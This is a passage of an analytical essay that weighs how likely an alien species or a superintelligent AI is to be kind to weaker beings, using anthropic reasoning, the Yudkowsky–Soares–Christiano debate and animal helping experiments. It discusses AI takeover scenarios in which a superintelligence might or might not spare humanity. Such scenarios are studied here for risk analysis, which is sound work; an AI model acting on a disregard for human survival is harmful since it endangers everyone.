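Humanity counts as one example because people are not independent trials. If we treated each of the more than eight billion people as an independent trial, Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next species we meet is unkind at about one in eight billion, which is absurd.

You won't learn much about how salty the soup is in a city's restaurants by eating a hundred spoonfuls from the same pot. Similarly, humans all inherited their brains from the same ancestors and learned from each other how to behave. If some accident made our ancestors kind, it helped to make all of us kind. We can learn how kind humans are and how much they vary by studying more people, but not how often such accidents happen to other species.

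Statisticians who run surveys have a formula for this. If you sample *n* members of one group, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, your sample is worth about as much as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. When *n* is huge, this is close to 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.9, because humans are much more like each other than like other intelligent species, eight billion people are worth about 1.1 cases. Even if *r* is only 0.1, they are worth about ten. Nobody knows the right value, since we would need other intelligent species to measure it, but it would have to be minute for the size of the human population to matter much.

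Spiegel and Turner treat life on Earth the same way. Earth has millions of species, but as far as anyone knows they all descend from a single origin, so together they are one case of life arising. Finding life on Mars that had started independently would be much stronger evidence against life being extremely rare than finding another million species on Earth.

A second intelligent species that had evolved separately from us would be just as useful for estimating how common kindness is. If it were kind, the person who started with the even spread over orders of magnitude would raise their estimate from 50% to 67%, and the pessimist would raise theirs from 3.6% to 50%. If it were unkind, the first person's estimate would fall from 50% to 33%, but their probability that fewer than one species in a thousand is kind would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

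## Whether the human example was bound to be observed

The calculations so far treated humans as a random draw from intelligent species. This could be wrong for two reasons. We might be asking about kindness only because we happen to have it, or our ancestors' kindness might have been necessary for us to be able to ask at all.

### The Texas sharpshooter

Christiano's list of arguments that kindness is unlikely included the objection that people who point to human kindness are like a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Every evolved species could look at its own quirks and conclude that they must be common, and every one of them could be wrong.

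Suppose a species might have any of 1,000 quirks, each of which occurs independently in 1% of species. The average species has ten of them, and only about one species in 23,000 has none, so nearly every species has some quirk it could call natural. If a species picks a quirk it already knows it has and counts itself as one success in one trial, it learns nothing about how common that quirk is, because it would have found a success however rare each quirk was.

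Christiano replied that any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will kill it or be kind to it, whatever that species is like. Even an unkind species would wonder, since wanting to stay alive is reason enough. It would be different if we had noticed that humans like art and concluded that our AI probably will too. We would be asking about art only because we like it, and a species without art would ask about something else.

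Suppose a hundred species are about to build AI, and only one of them is kind. All of them look at themselves for evidence about whether minds tend to be kind. Ninety-nine find no kindness and correctly suspect that it is rare, while the kind species is misled. By contrast, if only one of the hundred has art, only that species checks itself for art, so every species that checks finds it.

We could be the one misled species, but that would be bad luck rather than a mistake in reasoning. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives a similar example. Someone who knew they were born in Monaco, but had no idea how the world's population was divided among countries, should think it 75% likely that Monaco has more people than the United States. They would be wrong, but few people would be misled in this way because very few are born in Monaco.

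One participant in the thread went further and read the argument as saying that kindness is a yes-or-no question every species faces. Someone who knows nothing else should therefore start by giving kindness a 50% chance. This is no more justified than giving a 50% chance to an AI that only wants to dance the Macarena.

### Who judges the treatment

Soares thought kindness might still be being defined to fit the human example. He could see how many minds might naturally grant weaker beings' wishes within a limited budget, but he was much more skeptical that they would do right by those beings in a way that humans find intuitively reasonable.

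Suppose there are a hundred equally common styles of caring about the weak, and each species considers its own style sensible. If "kind" means "treats others in a way we find reasonable", every species will judge itself kind, although two species picked at random would share a style only one time in a hundred. We could then learn nothing from the human example about how often another mind would treat us acceptably.

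A commenter suggested a different standard, under which doing right by somebody means doing what *they* would call doing right by them. This makes the weaker party the judge, and every species can apply the same test to its own record. Humans can fail it, and mostly do with farmed chickens, so nobody can have chosen this standard to fit us.

How much the sharpshooter charge matters therefore depends on how we define kindness. The charge removes very little of the update from the human example if kindness means letting weaker beings stay alive and have some of what they want, but almost all of it if kindness means sharing our own idea of decent treatment.

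### Self-sampling and self-indication

The other possible bias would remain even if every species asked the same question. Perhaps unkind species destroy themselves, or never cooperate well enough to build computers. Then any species able to wonder about AI would find that it was kind, even if kindness were rare among evolved intelligences.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the same problem for intelligence. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life produced intelligent beings, all of those beings would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. Traits that intelligence doesn't require are more informative. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us. We would be here either way, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely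 as the first. We need to know whether observers like us could evolve without kindness, as they could without echolocation, or whether they require it, as they require a nervous system.

If kindness is like a nervous system, what we should conclude depends on how we reason from our own existence. There are two main proposals:

- The **self-sampling assumption** is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. The physicist Brandon Carter pioneered this approach, and the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom developed it.
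- The **self-indication assumption** is that your existence is a reason, other things being equal, to favor hypotheses on which there are many observers over hypotheses on which there are few. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, credits the idea to Dennis Dieks in 1992 and its development to several others, in particular Ken Olum. Bostrom, who criticized it, gave it its name.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under self-sampling alone, heads and tails are equally likely until you see your room number. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in such a room after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. Under self-indication, tails starts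 out 100 times as likely because it produces 100 times as many people, and learning that your room is one of the first ten makes the odds even.

### If only kind species can ask

Suppose that 1,000 intelligent species have evolved, all with the same population, and that either 50% or 1% of them are kind. If all of them can ask about kindness, 500 of them are kind on the first hypothesis and 10 on the second. Our own kindness then favors the first hypothesis by 50 to 1, whichever assumption we use.

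If only kind species can ask whether kindness is rare, 500 species ask under the first hypothesis and ten under the second, and all of them are kind. If we treat ourselves as a random sample from the species that ask, we were certain to find ourselves kind, so our kindness tells us nothing about which hypothesis is true. The self-indication assumption still favors the first hypothesis because it has 50 times as many observers like us.

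| Which species can ask | Kind species among those asking, if 50% are kind | The same, if 1% are kind | Odds for 50% over 1%, by self-sampling | Odds by self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Only kind ones | 500 of 500 | 10 of 10 | 1 to 1 | 50 to 1 |

Anyone who accepts self-indication can therefore ignore this selection effect, but they must also accept some strange conclusions. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, they should be almost certain that intelligence evolves fairly easily. Even if all the other evidence favored the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, they should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. And if they give any probability to there being infinitely many observers like us, they have to become certain of it. Ćirković considers the assumption *ad hoc*, with no compelling argument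 in its favor. It would be unwise to rest the case for kindness on it.

The self-sampling result has its own weakness because it depends on the reference class, the set of people we might have been. Suppose unkind species are intelligent but never get beyond farming villages. If the class includes those villagers, our kindness is informative again. Brewer and colleagues argue that the class must be at least as large as the group we are asking about, so a question about all evolved intelligent species requires a class that includes the villagers.

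They also note that this kind of sampling picks individuals, not civilizations. A species that lives in villages has far fewer members than one that builds cities, so even with the larger class we would probably find ourselves in a kind species. Let *r* be the number of observers in the class that an average unkind species contributes for every one that a kind species does. If a fraction *p* of species are kind, the chance of finding yourself in a kind one is

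*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

When *r* is 1, our kindness favors 50% over 1% by 50 to 1, as before. The odds fall to about 10 to 1 when *r* is a tenth, and to 2 to 1 when *r* is a hundredth. If ruthless species are instead more successful and *r* is 10, the odds rise to 90 to 1.

A partial selection effect does much less to weaken the evidence against kindness being *extremely* rare. Even if *r* is a thousandth, our kindness favors the hypothesis that one in two possible minds is kind over the hypothesis that one in a trillion is by about a billion to 1.

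### Life's early start on Earth

Astronomers have a version of this problem in which the selection is certain, since anyone who wonders about the origin of life must live on a planet that has it. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, points out that our presence fits life being extremely rare just as well as it fits life being common, because we would find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life even if there were only one.

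Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, disagrees. He thinks we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it arose, and he compares this to asking whether your parents were using contraception when they conceived you. If a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it, and both kinds of couple are equally common, your existence makes it 99% likely that your parents weren't using any. By similar reasoning, he puts the probability that life arises easily on planets like Earth above 91%. Applied to kindness, his method would give odds of 50 to 1 even if only kind species could ask whether kindness is rare.

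But some couples use contraception and others don't, and most people are children of couples who don't. Each of Whitmire's two hypotheses about life is supposed to hold on every Earth-like planet, and whichever is true, everyone who asks lives on a planet where life arose.

Most of the debate is about a further piece of evidence, how early life appeared on Earth. This too could be a selection effect. If intelligence takes nearly four billion years to evolve, then among planets as old as Earth, only those where life began early will have intelligent life.

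Spiegel and Turner allowed for this by treating the origin of life as a random event with a constant chance of happening in each period once a planet is habitable. They assumed that evolution then needs some minimum time to produce curious beings, which sets a deadline for life to begin. If life arises very easily, it will almost certainly begin soon. If it is very unlikely to arise, but did so before the deadline, it is equally likely to have begun at any time up to then. The evidence therefore favors easy life over hard life by roughly

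time available before the deadline ÷ time life took to appear

In the optimistic case, life took at most 200 million of the three billion years available, so the odds are 15 to 1. In the conservative cases, it took 800 million of 900 million years, so the odds are 1.1 to 1. Even in the optimistic case, a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from one origin per million years to one per trillion, leaves a 12% probability that life would arise less than once in a billion years.

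The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, didn't assume a minimum time for intelligence to evolve. He treated its arrival as a second random event and estimated both rates together, with both events having to fit into the roughly 5.3 billion years for which Earth can support beings like us. If intelligence usually takes far longer than it did here, the odds for fast over slow life are

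5.3 billion years ÷ (2 × time to the first evidence of life)

The oldest undisputed fossils, from about 940 million years after Earth became habitable, give odds of 2.8 to 1. Disputed chemical traces from about 300 million years give 8.7 to 1. Both figures are minimums, since the odds are higher if intelligence evolves faster. Kipping also found odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were repeated.

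Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the result with a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. This raises the odds to 13 to 1. He cautions that the date may prove wrong and that Earth-like conditions may be rare.

In these studies, the informative evidence is whatever our existence didn't require. Life had to begin early enough for us to evolve, but it could have begun later than it did. Likewise, a species may need to be good to its children and trading partners before it can build computers, but it has no obvious need to send food to strangers in a famine or to pay more for eggs so that male chicks aren't killed. If human kindness stopped at the people whose help we needed, we would have more reason to suspect a selection effect.

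We can't use the comparison to estimate how likely kindness is, though. Astronomers know roughly how much time life had, but nobody knows how often species that are good to their partners also become kind to the powerless. If they always do, kindness to the powerless is no more informative than the cooperation that produced it.

Evidence from other animals could avoid the problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that the selection effect applies only to our own line of ancestors. Octopuses can learn and use tools, although our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Kindness in animals so distantly related to us would be hard to explain as something we were bound to find. Kindness in elephants would be weaker evidence, because our last common ancestor with them is more recent and already looked after its young.

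### How strict the selection would have to be

A species probably doesn't have to be kind to build advanced technology. People can cooperate for wages or out of fear of punishment, and they can raise their own children without caring about anyone else's. Concentration camp prisoners built V-2 rockets for Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union used prisoners in its atomic bomb project. Great cruelty to the powerless didn't prevent advanced engineering in either country. But both were human societies, so they don't prove that a wholly unkind species could do as well.

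If kindness is extremely rare, selection also has to be nearly perfect to explain why we observe a kind species. Suppose one intelligent species in a trillion is kind, and one unkind species in a billion still builds computers. Then about a thousand unkind species ask about AI for every kind species that does, and we would be very surprised to find ourselves in a kind one.

Even perfect selection needs at least one kind species. If *N* intelligent species have evolved, the chance that at least one of them is kind is

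1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Brewer and colleagues derive a formula like this for the chance that observers exist anywhere. If a million intelligent species have evolved and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about one in a million. So anyone who explains our kindness by selection and thinks kindness is that rare must also assume a universe with about a trillion intelligent species.

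Even a small chance that only kind species can ask whether kindness is rare weakens Christiano's argument, because under such perfect selection we were certain to be kind. Suppose we treat ourselves as a random draw from the species that can ask, in a universe large enough that some kind species was bound to exist. The prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude gives a species a 3.6% chance of being kind. Without selection, the human example raises this to 50%. If we begin with a 10% probability of perfect selection, finding that we are kind raises that probability to about 75%, and our estimate that an evolved intelligent species is kind rises only to 15%. If we begin with a 1% probability, it rises to 22%, and the estimate rises to 40%.

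The 1% figure is easier to defend, because selection would require that hardly any unkind species succeed by any route. With that figure, most of the update remains, but we can no longer be nearly certain that kindness isn't extremely rare. The probability that fewer than one species in a thousand is kind would be about 16%, compared with 0.1% if there were no chance of selection.

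## Whether the causes of human kindness make it a fluke

Even if nothing guaranteed that we would find ourselves kind, our kindness might still be the result of a long run of luck. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it depended on many details of how humans evolved, so other intelligent species would seldom share it. Their argument would have to be strong to cancel most of the evidence from the human example that kindness is common.

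### The argument from contingency

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares begins with the view he wants to refute. People are fairly good at telling who really cares about them and who only wants something, and they prefer to deal with those who care, which could be why callous people remain a minority. Perhaps, then, nearly any mind that grows up among others learns to care about them because caring benefits it.

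Soares agrees that caring helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making them easier to trust and so better at forming alliances. But he thinks other traits could have had the same effect. A creature could win trust through a long record of honesty, or by having a mind so transparent that nobody had to guess its intentions. It could even merge with potential allies as soon as it met them. These alternatives make kindness less certain but don't rule it out, since humans value a reputation for honesty and are also kind.

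Even species whose members earned trust by adopting some of each other's goals might differ greatly in how much of those goals they adopted, how long their patience lasted, which kinds of cheating they noticed, and where they drew the line between tolerance and friendship. Power corrupts humans, and Soares suggests that a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an alien in a slightly different way, so that it betrayed us when we had no reason to expect it. He also thinks that many minds would lose such values after reflecting on them.

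Empathy may be another accident. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why you wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict which neighbors were friends and which were about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain and could use it to pretend to be the other person, with that person's knowledge and wants, and see what thoughts came up. This pretending isn't fully separate from our own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurts a little. Yudkowsky and Soares say the real story is probably more complicated and may have begun long before primates.

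Yudkowsky gave a similar account in an older essay collected on the site Read the Sequences. In his account, people came to sympathize first with relatives and then with allies who traded favors. Evolution could have given us an abstract wish that our relatives get what they want, but that would have required defining "wanting", and the machinery for mirroring other people already existed.

The essay *Against empathy-by-default* disputes the related idea that a mammal's brain produces empathy by default because "I am happy" and "someone else is happy" are similar situations. It argues that they aren't very similar, and that brains attach quite different feelings to partly similar situations all the time. If that is right, our ancestors probably became sympathetic because sympathy helped them reproduce, and other species in the same position might have become sympathetic too. But learning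 to predict its neighbors wouldn't necessarily make a species kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution might have given them instincts that track exactly how much ancestry they share with each individual, such as 50% or 12.5%. They might then ally only with relatives or by explicit agreement, and have no general goodwill toward strangers. In humans, friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into such goodwill while our ancestors weren't smart enough to work out explicitly whom to help.

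The supplement adds culture to the list of accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, played a large part in ending slavery. They doubt that every possible history would have led to the same result. But people in other traditions have also called for care for the powerless. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka, a Buddhist, issued inscriptions that protected many kinds of animals and announced medical care for both people and animals. These traditions all arose in one species, so they show only that human brains can reach such ideas by more than one route. Besides, very small amounts of kindness may not require a universal moral code.

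### How many aliens would be kind

In a 2023 debate, the programmer George Hotz suggested that if aliens showed up here, we would be dead. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on the aliens. According to a transcript in the comments on *summary of and thoughts on the hotz yudkowsky debate*, he said that if he knew nothing else about them, he might give them "something like a five percent chance of being nice". In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use a lower figure, but only as an illustration, when they write that they would be saddened, not shocked, to learn that 1% of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves.

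Soares gave odds on a different question in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, a 2022 essay that Rob Bensinger expanded from Soares's draft. He estimated how good the future would be, by broad human standards, if an alien species shaped it with the help of superintelligence. His odds work out to about a 46% chance of a future that is at least "pretty good", 49% for one he calls "meh", and 5% for a mild dystopia. He called these numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff.

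A species could build a good future for itself and still kill us, and Soares was gloomier about how aliens would treat us. He tentatively guessed that many would be grudging trade partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly. He thought much depended on how often three conditions coincide in a species' history. Its members have to depend on more than their own relatives, not be intelligent enough to calculate what each act of help is worth to them, and develop too quickly for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again.

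None of these figures estimates how common it is for a species to have the tiny amounts of kindness that Christiano was asking about. We wouldn't call a species nice if it spent a billionth of its resources on us, but that might be enough to keep us alive. So someone could agree with Yudkowsky's 5% and still expect far more than 5% of species to have a degree of kindness above a trillionth. Soares's condition about speed also matters less for such small amounts, because natural selection can hardly remove them.

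### Ten things that had to go right, or ten chances

In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano linked to a longer explanation by Yudkowsky and summarized it. By his account, Yudkowsky listed about ten contingencies behind human kindness, and concluded that aliens were unlikely to follow a similar route. Christiano's summary mentions these:

- Humans needed to trade favors.
- They weren't smart enough to keep explicit track of favors and kinship.
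- Their allies tended to be the people nearby, so it paid to be nice to whoever was around.
- They used empathy to model each other.
- They came to have religion and a belief in objective moral truths, for reasons that could have turned out otherwise.
- Evolution didn't work on them for long after they became smart enough to replace kind impulses with calculation.

Christiano thought this list supported the opposite conclusion. Kindness didn't seem to him to need a special combination of all ten factors. Each seemed to add some kindness, and other species would have their own mix. He found it wildly implausible to call kindness "super weird" after naming five separate mechanisms that could produce it.

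The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose there are ten factors and each species has an even chance of having each one, independently of the others. If a species needs all ten to be kind, the chance is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

If any three are enough, a species fails only when it has none, one or two of them. There are 1, 10 and 45 ways for that to happen, out of 1,024 possible combinations, so the chance of kindness is

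1 − 56/1,024 ≈ 95%

The same ten contingencies can therefore make kindness either a fluke or close to inevitable.

| Factors a species needs, out of ten | Chance of kindness if each factor has a 50% chance | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 65% |
| Any three | 95% | 7% |
| Any five | 62% | 0.2% |
| Any eight | 5.5% | 4 in 10 million |
| Any nine | 1.1% | 9 in a billion |
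| All ten | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |

If each of the ten factors has an even chance of being present, assuming that a species needs at least eight gives a figure close to Yudkowsky's 5%, and assuming that it needs at least nine gives a figure close to the supplement's 1%. The figure would also be low if a species needed only three factors but each was fairly rare. We would have to know how the factors work to choose between these assumptions.

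Some of the ten factors look more necessary than others. A solitary species that never traded favors would have had little reason to become kind, whereas religion and empathy look more like substitutes. If two of the ten are indispensable and any two of the remaining eight are enough, the chance of kindness is about 24%. The factors may also occur together, because a species that lives in groups is more likely both to trade favors and to need to predict its neighbors. If each species had either all ten or none, the chance would be 50% no matter how many it needed.

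Christiano also pointed out that anyone explaining human kindness will pick the factors that humans happen to have. If twenty features could each make a species kinder, and each had an even chance of occurring, a species with ten of them would be average. Its members might list those ten and marvel that all of them had occurred together, although 99.98% of species would have at least three of the twenty.

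Christiano also wrote that adding more factors tends to reduce the variance of kindness between species, if the factors add up. This is true of the spread relative to the average, but the variance itself grows as independent factors are added. With ten even-chance factors worth one unit of kindness each, the average species has 5 units and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 1.6. With a hundred such factors, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so the spread falls from 32% of the average to 10%. More factors therefore make it less likely that humans are proportionally far kinder than average, which is the comparison Christiano needs.

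This works only if the effects of the factors add. If they multiply, each additional factor widens the range of kindness across species. Suppose that humans have all ten factors and spend a thousandth of their resources on the weak, and that each missing factor cuts that share to a tenth. A typical species would have five of the factors and spend about one part in a hundred million. That is a hundred thousand times less than humans spend, but ten thousand times more than a trillionth.

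### Relatives and returned favors

Biologists have two standard explanations of why animals help each other. One is kin selection. A gene that makes you help your relatives can spread because they may carry copies of the same gene. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favors an act of help if

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely related they are. For full siblings *r* is 1/2 and for first cousins it is 1/8, the same 50% and 12.5% that the mathematical aliens keep track of. Suppose you could help somebody have three more children by having one fewer yourself. If you help a sibling, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than the *c* of 1, so selection favors helping. If you help a cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, so selection works against it. For a stranger *r* is about zero, so no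 benefit is large enough.

The other explanation is reciprocity. If *w* is the chance that the recipient will later do you a favor of the same size, helping pays on average when

*wb* > *c*

With the same numbers, helping benefits the helper on average if the chance of a returned favor (*w*) is above one third. *Guinea baboons are strategic cooperators* (Formaux, Sperber and colleagues, 2023) showed that baboons can keep up a high level of cooperation by returning favors and choosing their partners. Formaux and colleagues think our common ancestor with baboons could probably do this too. But reciprocity gives you no reason to help a being that will never be able to return the favor, because *w* is then zero.

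So neither explanation directly predicts care for strangers who have no power, which is the kindness in dispute. Yet people do show it. *Helping in humans and other animals* mentions donations to victims of natural disasters in distant countries, though it isn't clear how the donors could get anything back.

One possible reason is that animals don't calculate *rb* or *wb*. They have feelings that usually lead to the same result. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The same feeling can occur when there is no danger, as when we grimace at bitter medicine that would do us good. Sympathy may work the same way. If most of the people our ancestors met were relatives or possible allies, being moved by anyone's distress would have worked nearly as well as being selective, and it would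 also have made them feel sympathy for captives, foreigners and calves.

Christiano thought that simple versions of this story don't work, because humans can easily tell kin from strangers and the powerful from the weak, and still care a little about all of them. The story has to explain why we care less about powerless strangers but don't stop caring altogether. Weak selection could be part of the answer, since evolution would have strongly favored caring much less about strangers than about our children, but would hardly have favored losing the last millionth of our concern for strangers.

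An explanation of human kindness should also fit what we see in other species. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, theories of how cooperation evolves usually rely on groups and repeated encounters, but many other animals also live in groups and meet the same individuals repeatedly. If these conditions tend to produce kindness, we should find some in those animals too.

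### Rats that open doors

The best-known test is a 2011 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason. They put a rat in an arena where a cagemate was shut in a narrow tube with a door that opened only from outside. Over a series of sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in controls where no rat was trapped. Rats that also had chocolate within reach still freed their cagemates and usually left them some of the chocolate.

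The rats might have wanted company. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) report that one group of researchers found that rats didn't help if they couldn't interact with the freed rat afterward, but another found that they helped anyway. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review mainly about rescue among ants, describes an experiment designed to settle the point. One rat was in a chamber of water, and another, in a dry chamber, could pull a chain to let it out. The dry rats pulled the chain even though it released the wet rats into a third chamber, where the two couldn't meet.

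The review also describes a later study in which rats that had learned to free a cagemate went on opening the tube just as often and as quickly when it was empty, as if out of habit or because they liked opening it. But in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats that already knew how to open the door did so more often and sooner for a cagemate than for an empty tube.

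*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* suggests that rats help partly because they are distressed themselves. Rats given an anti-anxiety drug failed to free a trapped cagemate, though they still opened a tube to get chocolate. The paper also cites an experiment in which rats let a soaked companion into their dry area but left the door shut when the companion's pool had no water. So rats seem to respond to another rat's trouble. They may be trying to relieve their own discomfort instead of helping the other rat for its own sake, but human sympathy could begin with much the same discomfort.

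Rats are also selective about whom they help. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that rats freed strangers of their own strain as readily as cagemates, but not strangers of another strain. After living with a single rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. Apparently, social experience rather than genetic relatedness determined whom they helped. This fits Soares's claim that the details of caring depend on a creature's history, but it also shows that a little experience can be enough for rats to start helping a new group.

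Newen and colleagues think rats have a form of empathy that falls short of the human kind, and they don't expect more experiments to show that rats are either fully empathetic or not empathetic at all.

### Monkeys, parrots and magpies

Our closest relatives do surprisingly badly in such experiments. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that bonobos failed two standard tests of helping, and some experiments with chimpanzees have also found no helping. Marmosets, small South American monkeys that are much more distantly related to us, do better. According to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, members of a captive family may share up to 80% of the food they get in tests, and adults often call the young over to take it.

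In both marmosets and humans, individuals other than the mother help care for infants. In one comparison of 15 primate species, researchers gave animals the chance to provide food to others in their group. The amount of shared infant care in a species was the best predictor of how much its members helped. Some biologists therefore think that shared infant care made humans and marmosets more helpful, independently of each other.

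*Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* (Burkart 2015) found some support for this idea within a single species. Male marmosets do more infant care than females other than the mother. Among 49 marmosets, groups with more female helpers were less generous. The comparison between species is weaker than it looks, though. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid* notes that all the cooperative breeders in that comparison, apart from humans, belonged to one family of monkeys. They may have inherited their generosity from a single ancestor, in which case they count as one example. Cotton-top tamarins, from the same family, and meerkats also share infant care, but both have failed some tests of helping.

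Birds are a better check on whether helpfulness can arise independently. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes an experiment with parrots that had learned to exchange tokens for food. A bird with tokens couldn't reach the experimenter but could pass a token to the next compartment. In the main condition, a neighbor there could exchange the token for food. In the controls, the compartment was empty or the neighbor couldn't make the exchange. African grey parrots helped their neighbors, while blue-throated macaws did not.

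Another study makes the parrots look less selfless. Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm*, let eight African greys choose between a token that earned food for both birds and one that earned food only for the chooser. The birds didn't favor the generous token when the same bird always chose. They chose it more often when they took turns, which looks more like reciprocity than kindness. Azure-winged magpies, which help raise each other's young, have also given conflicting results. In one experiment they gave food to other members of their group, but *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports an experiment in which they didn't pass tokens to a partner.

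In these experiments the helper gives up almost nothing, so they test for something close to the small degrees of kindness Christiano had in mind. An animal that won't pass a token it has no use for may lack even that much kindness, or it may not have understood the task. Most partners were familiar animals that might later return the favor, so even when animals helped, they weren't clearly being kind to powerless strangers.

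### Shared ancestry and separate origins

Helping in other animals is evidence that kindness arises easily, but only if it evolved separately from ours. Chimpanzees and bonobos are the least useful evidence because we shared an ancestor with them as recently as perhaps seven million years ago. The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, quoted in *Toward a sociology of evolution in the Anthropocene*, think this ancestor already had a tendency to help.

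Our last common ancestor with rats, which lived roughly 90 million years ago, was a mammal that nursed its young. *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?* suggests that empathy may have evolved partly because parents who noticed their offspring's distress kept more of them alive. If so, humans and rats may both have inherited the beginnings of sympathy from that ancestor. Marmosets are more closely related to us than rats are, but their shared infant care probably evolved independently of ours, which is some evidence that shared care can evolve more than once.

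The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and the two groups probably evolved most of their parental care separately. If parrots and magpies are helpful, they are therefore much better evidence that helpfulness can evolve more than once than helpful mammals would be. Birds also show that several supposed accidents behind human kindness are not rare, such as living in groups, caring for others' young and returning favors. We don't know how often these traits would lead to concern for the powerless in a species smart enough to build computers.

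Some species of ants, which are more distant still, dig out nestmates trapped in sand, though in experiments they have typically ignored trapped ants from other colonies. Nestmates are usually close relatives, so Hamilton's rule can explain the rescues without assuming any general sympathy. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an old science fiction idea that aliens as closely related to each other as ants are would cooperate very well and feel nothing for us.

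## Diverse and inconsistent preferences

Kindness is one of many things humans want, and not the main one. We also want food, status, music and revenge, and many of these wants conflict. Christiano thinks this messiness is a reason to expect a little kindness in other minds too. In his comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he wrote that the messier a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. A mind with many unrelated preferences has more chances for one of them to be kind than a mind with a single goal.

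Christiano mentioned both diverse and incoherent preferences. A mind with diverse preferences wants many things but may still rank all outcomes consistently, whereas an incoherent mind makes choices that don't fit any single ranking.

### Many chances to be kind

Suppose a mind has *n* preferences, and each has a probability *q* of being kind, independently of the others. The chance that none of them is kind is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is kind is

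1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

When *n* times *q* is far below 1, this is very close to *nq*.

| Independent preferences (*n*) | Chance that each is kind (*q*) | Chance that at least one is kind |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion | One in a trillion | 63% |
| One thousand | One in a trillion | One in a billion |
| One trillion | One in 10^30 | One in 10^18 |

If a mind has a trillion preferences and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance, *q*, of being kind, the average mind has one kind preference, but some minds have several and 37% have none. If *q* is one in 10^30, the chance that a mind with a trillion preferences has a kind one is only about one in 10^18. So diversity doesn't help if kindness is about as rare as a love of one exact squiggle. The formula doesn't determine *q*. Estimates based on description length vary enormously, and the human example is evidence against the smallest ones. If one in a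 trillion and one in 10^30 are equally likely values of *q*, a mind with a trillion preferences has about a 32% chance of having a kind one.

Yudkowsky uses a similar calculation in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) to answer people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of energy to spare. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Even if he spent everything on random $77 purchases, he would run out of money before making three billion of them, and there are many more possible purchases than that.

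The number of purchases is about 2.2 billion. If Arnault chose among ten billion equally likely purchases, the chance of his making any particular one would be about 20%. With a trillion, it would be 0.2%. The example therefore also depends on *q*. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but argues that having plenty of money doesn't make him want to make any particular purchase.

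Diversity also doesn't increase the average amount of kindness. If all *n* preferences have equal weight, each has 1/*n* of the total, so the expected weight of the kind ones is

*n* × *q* × 1/*n* = *q*

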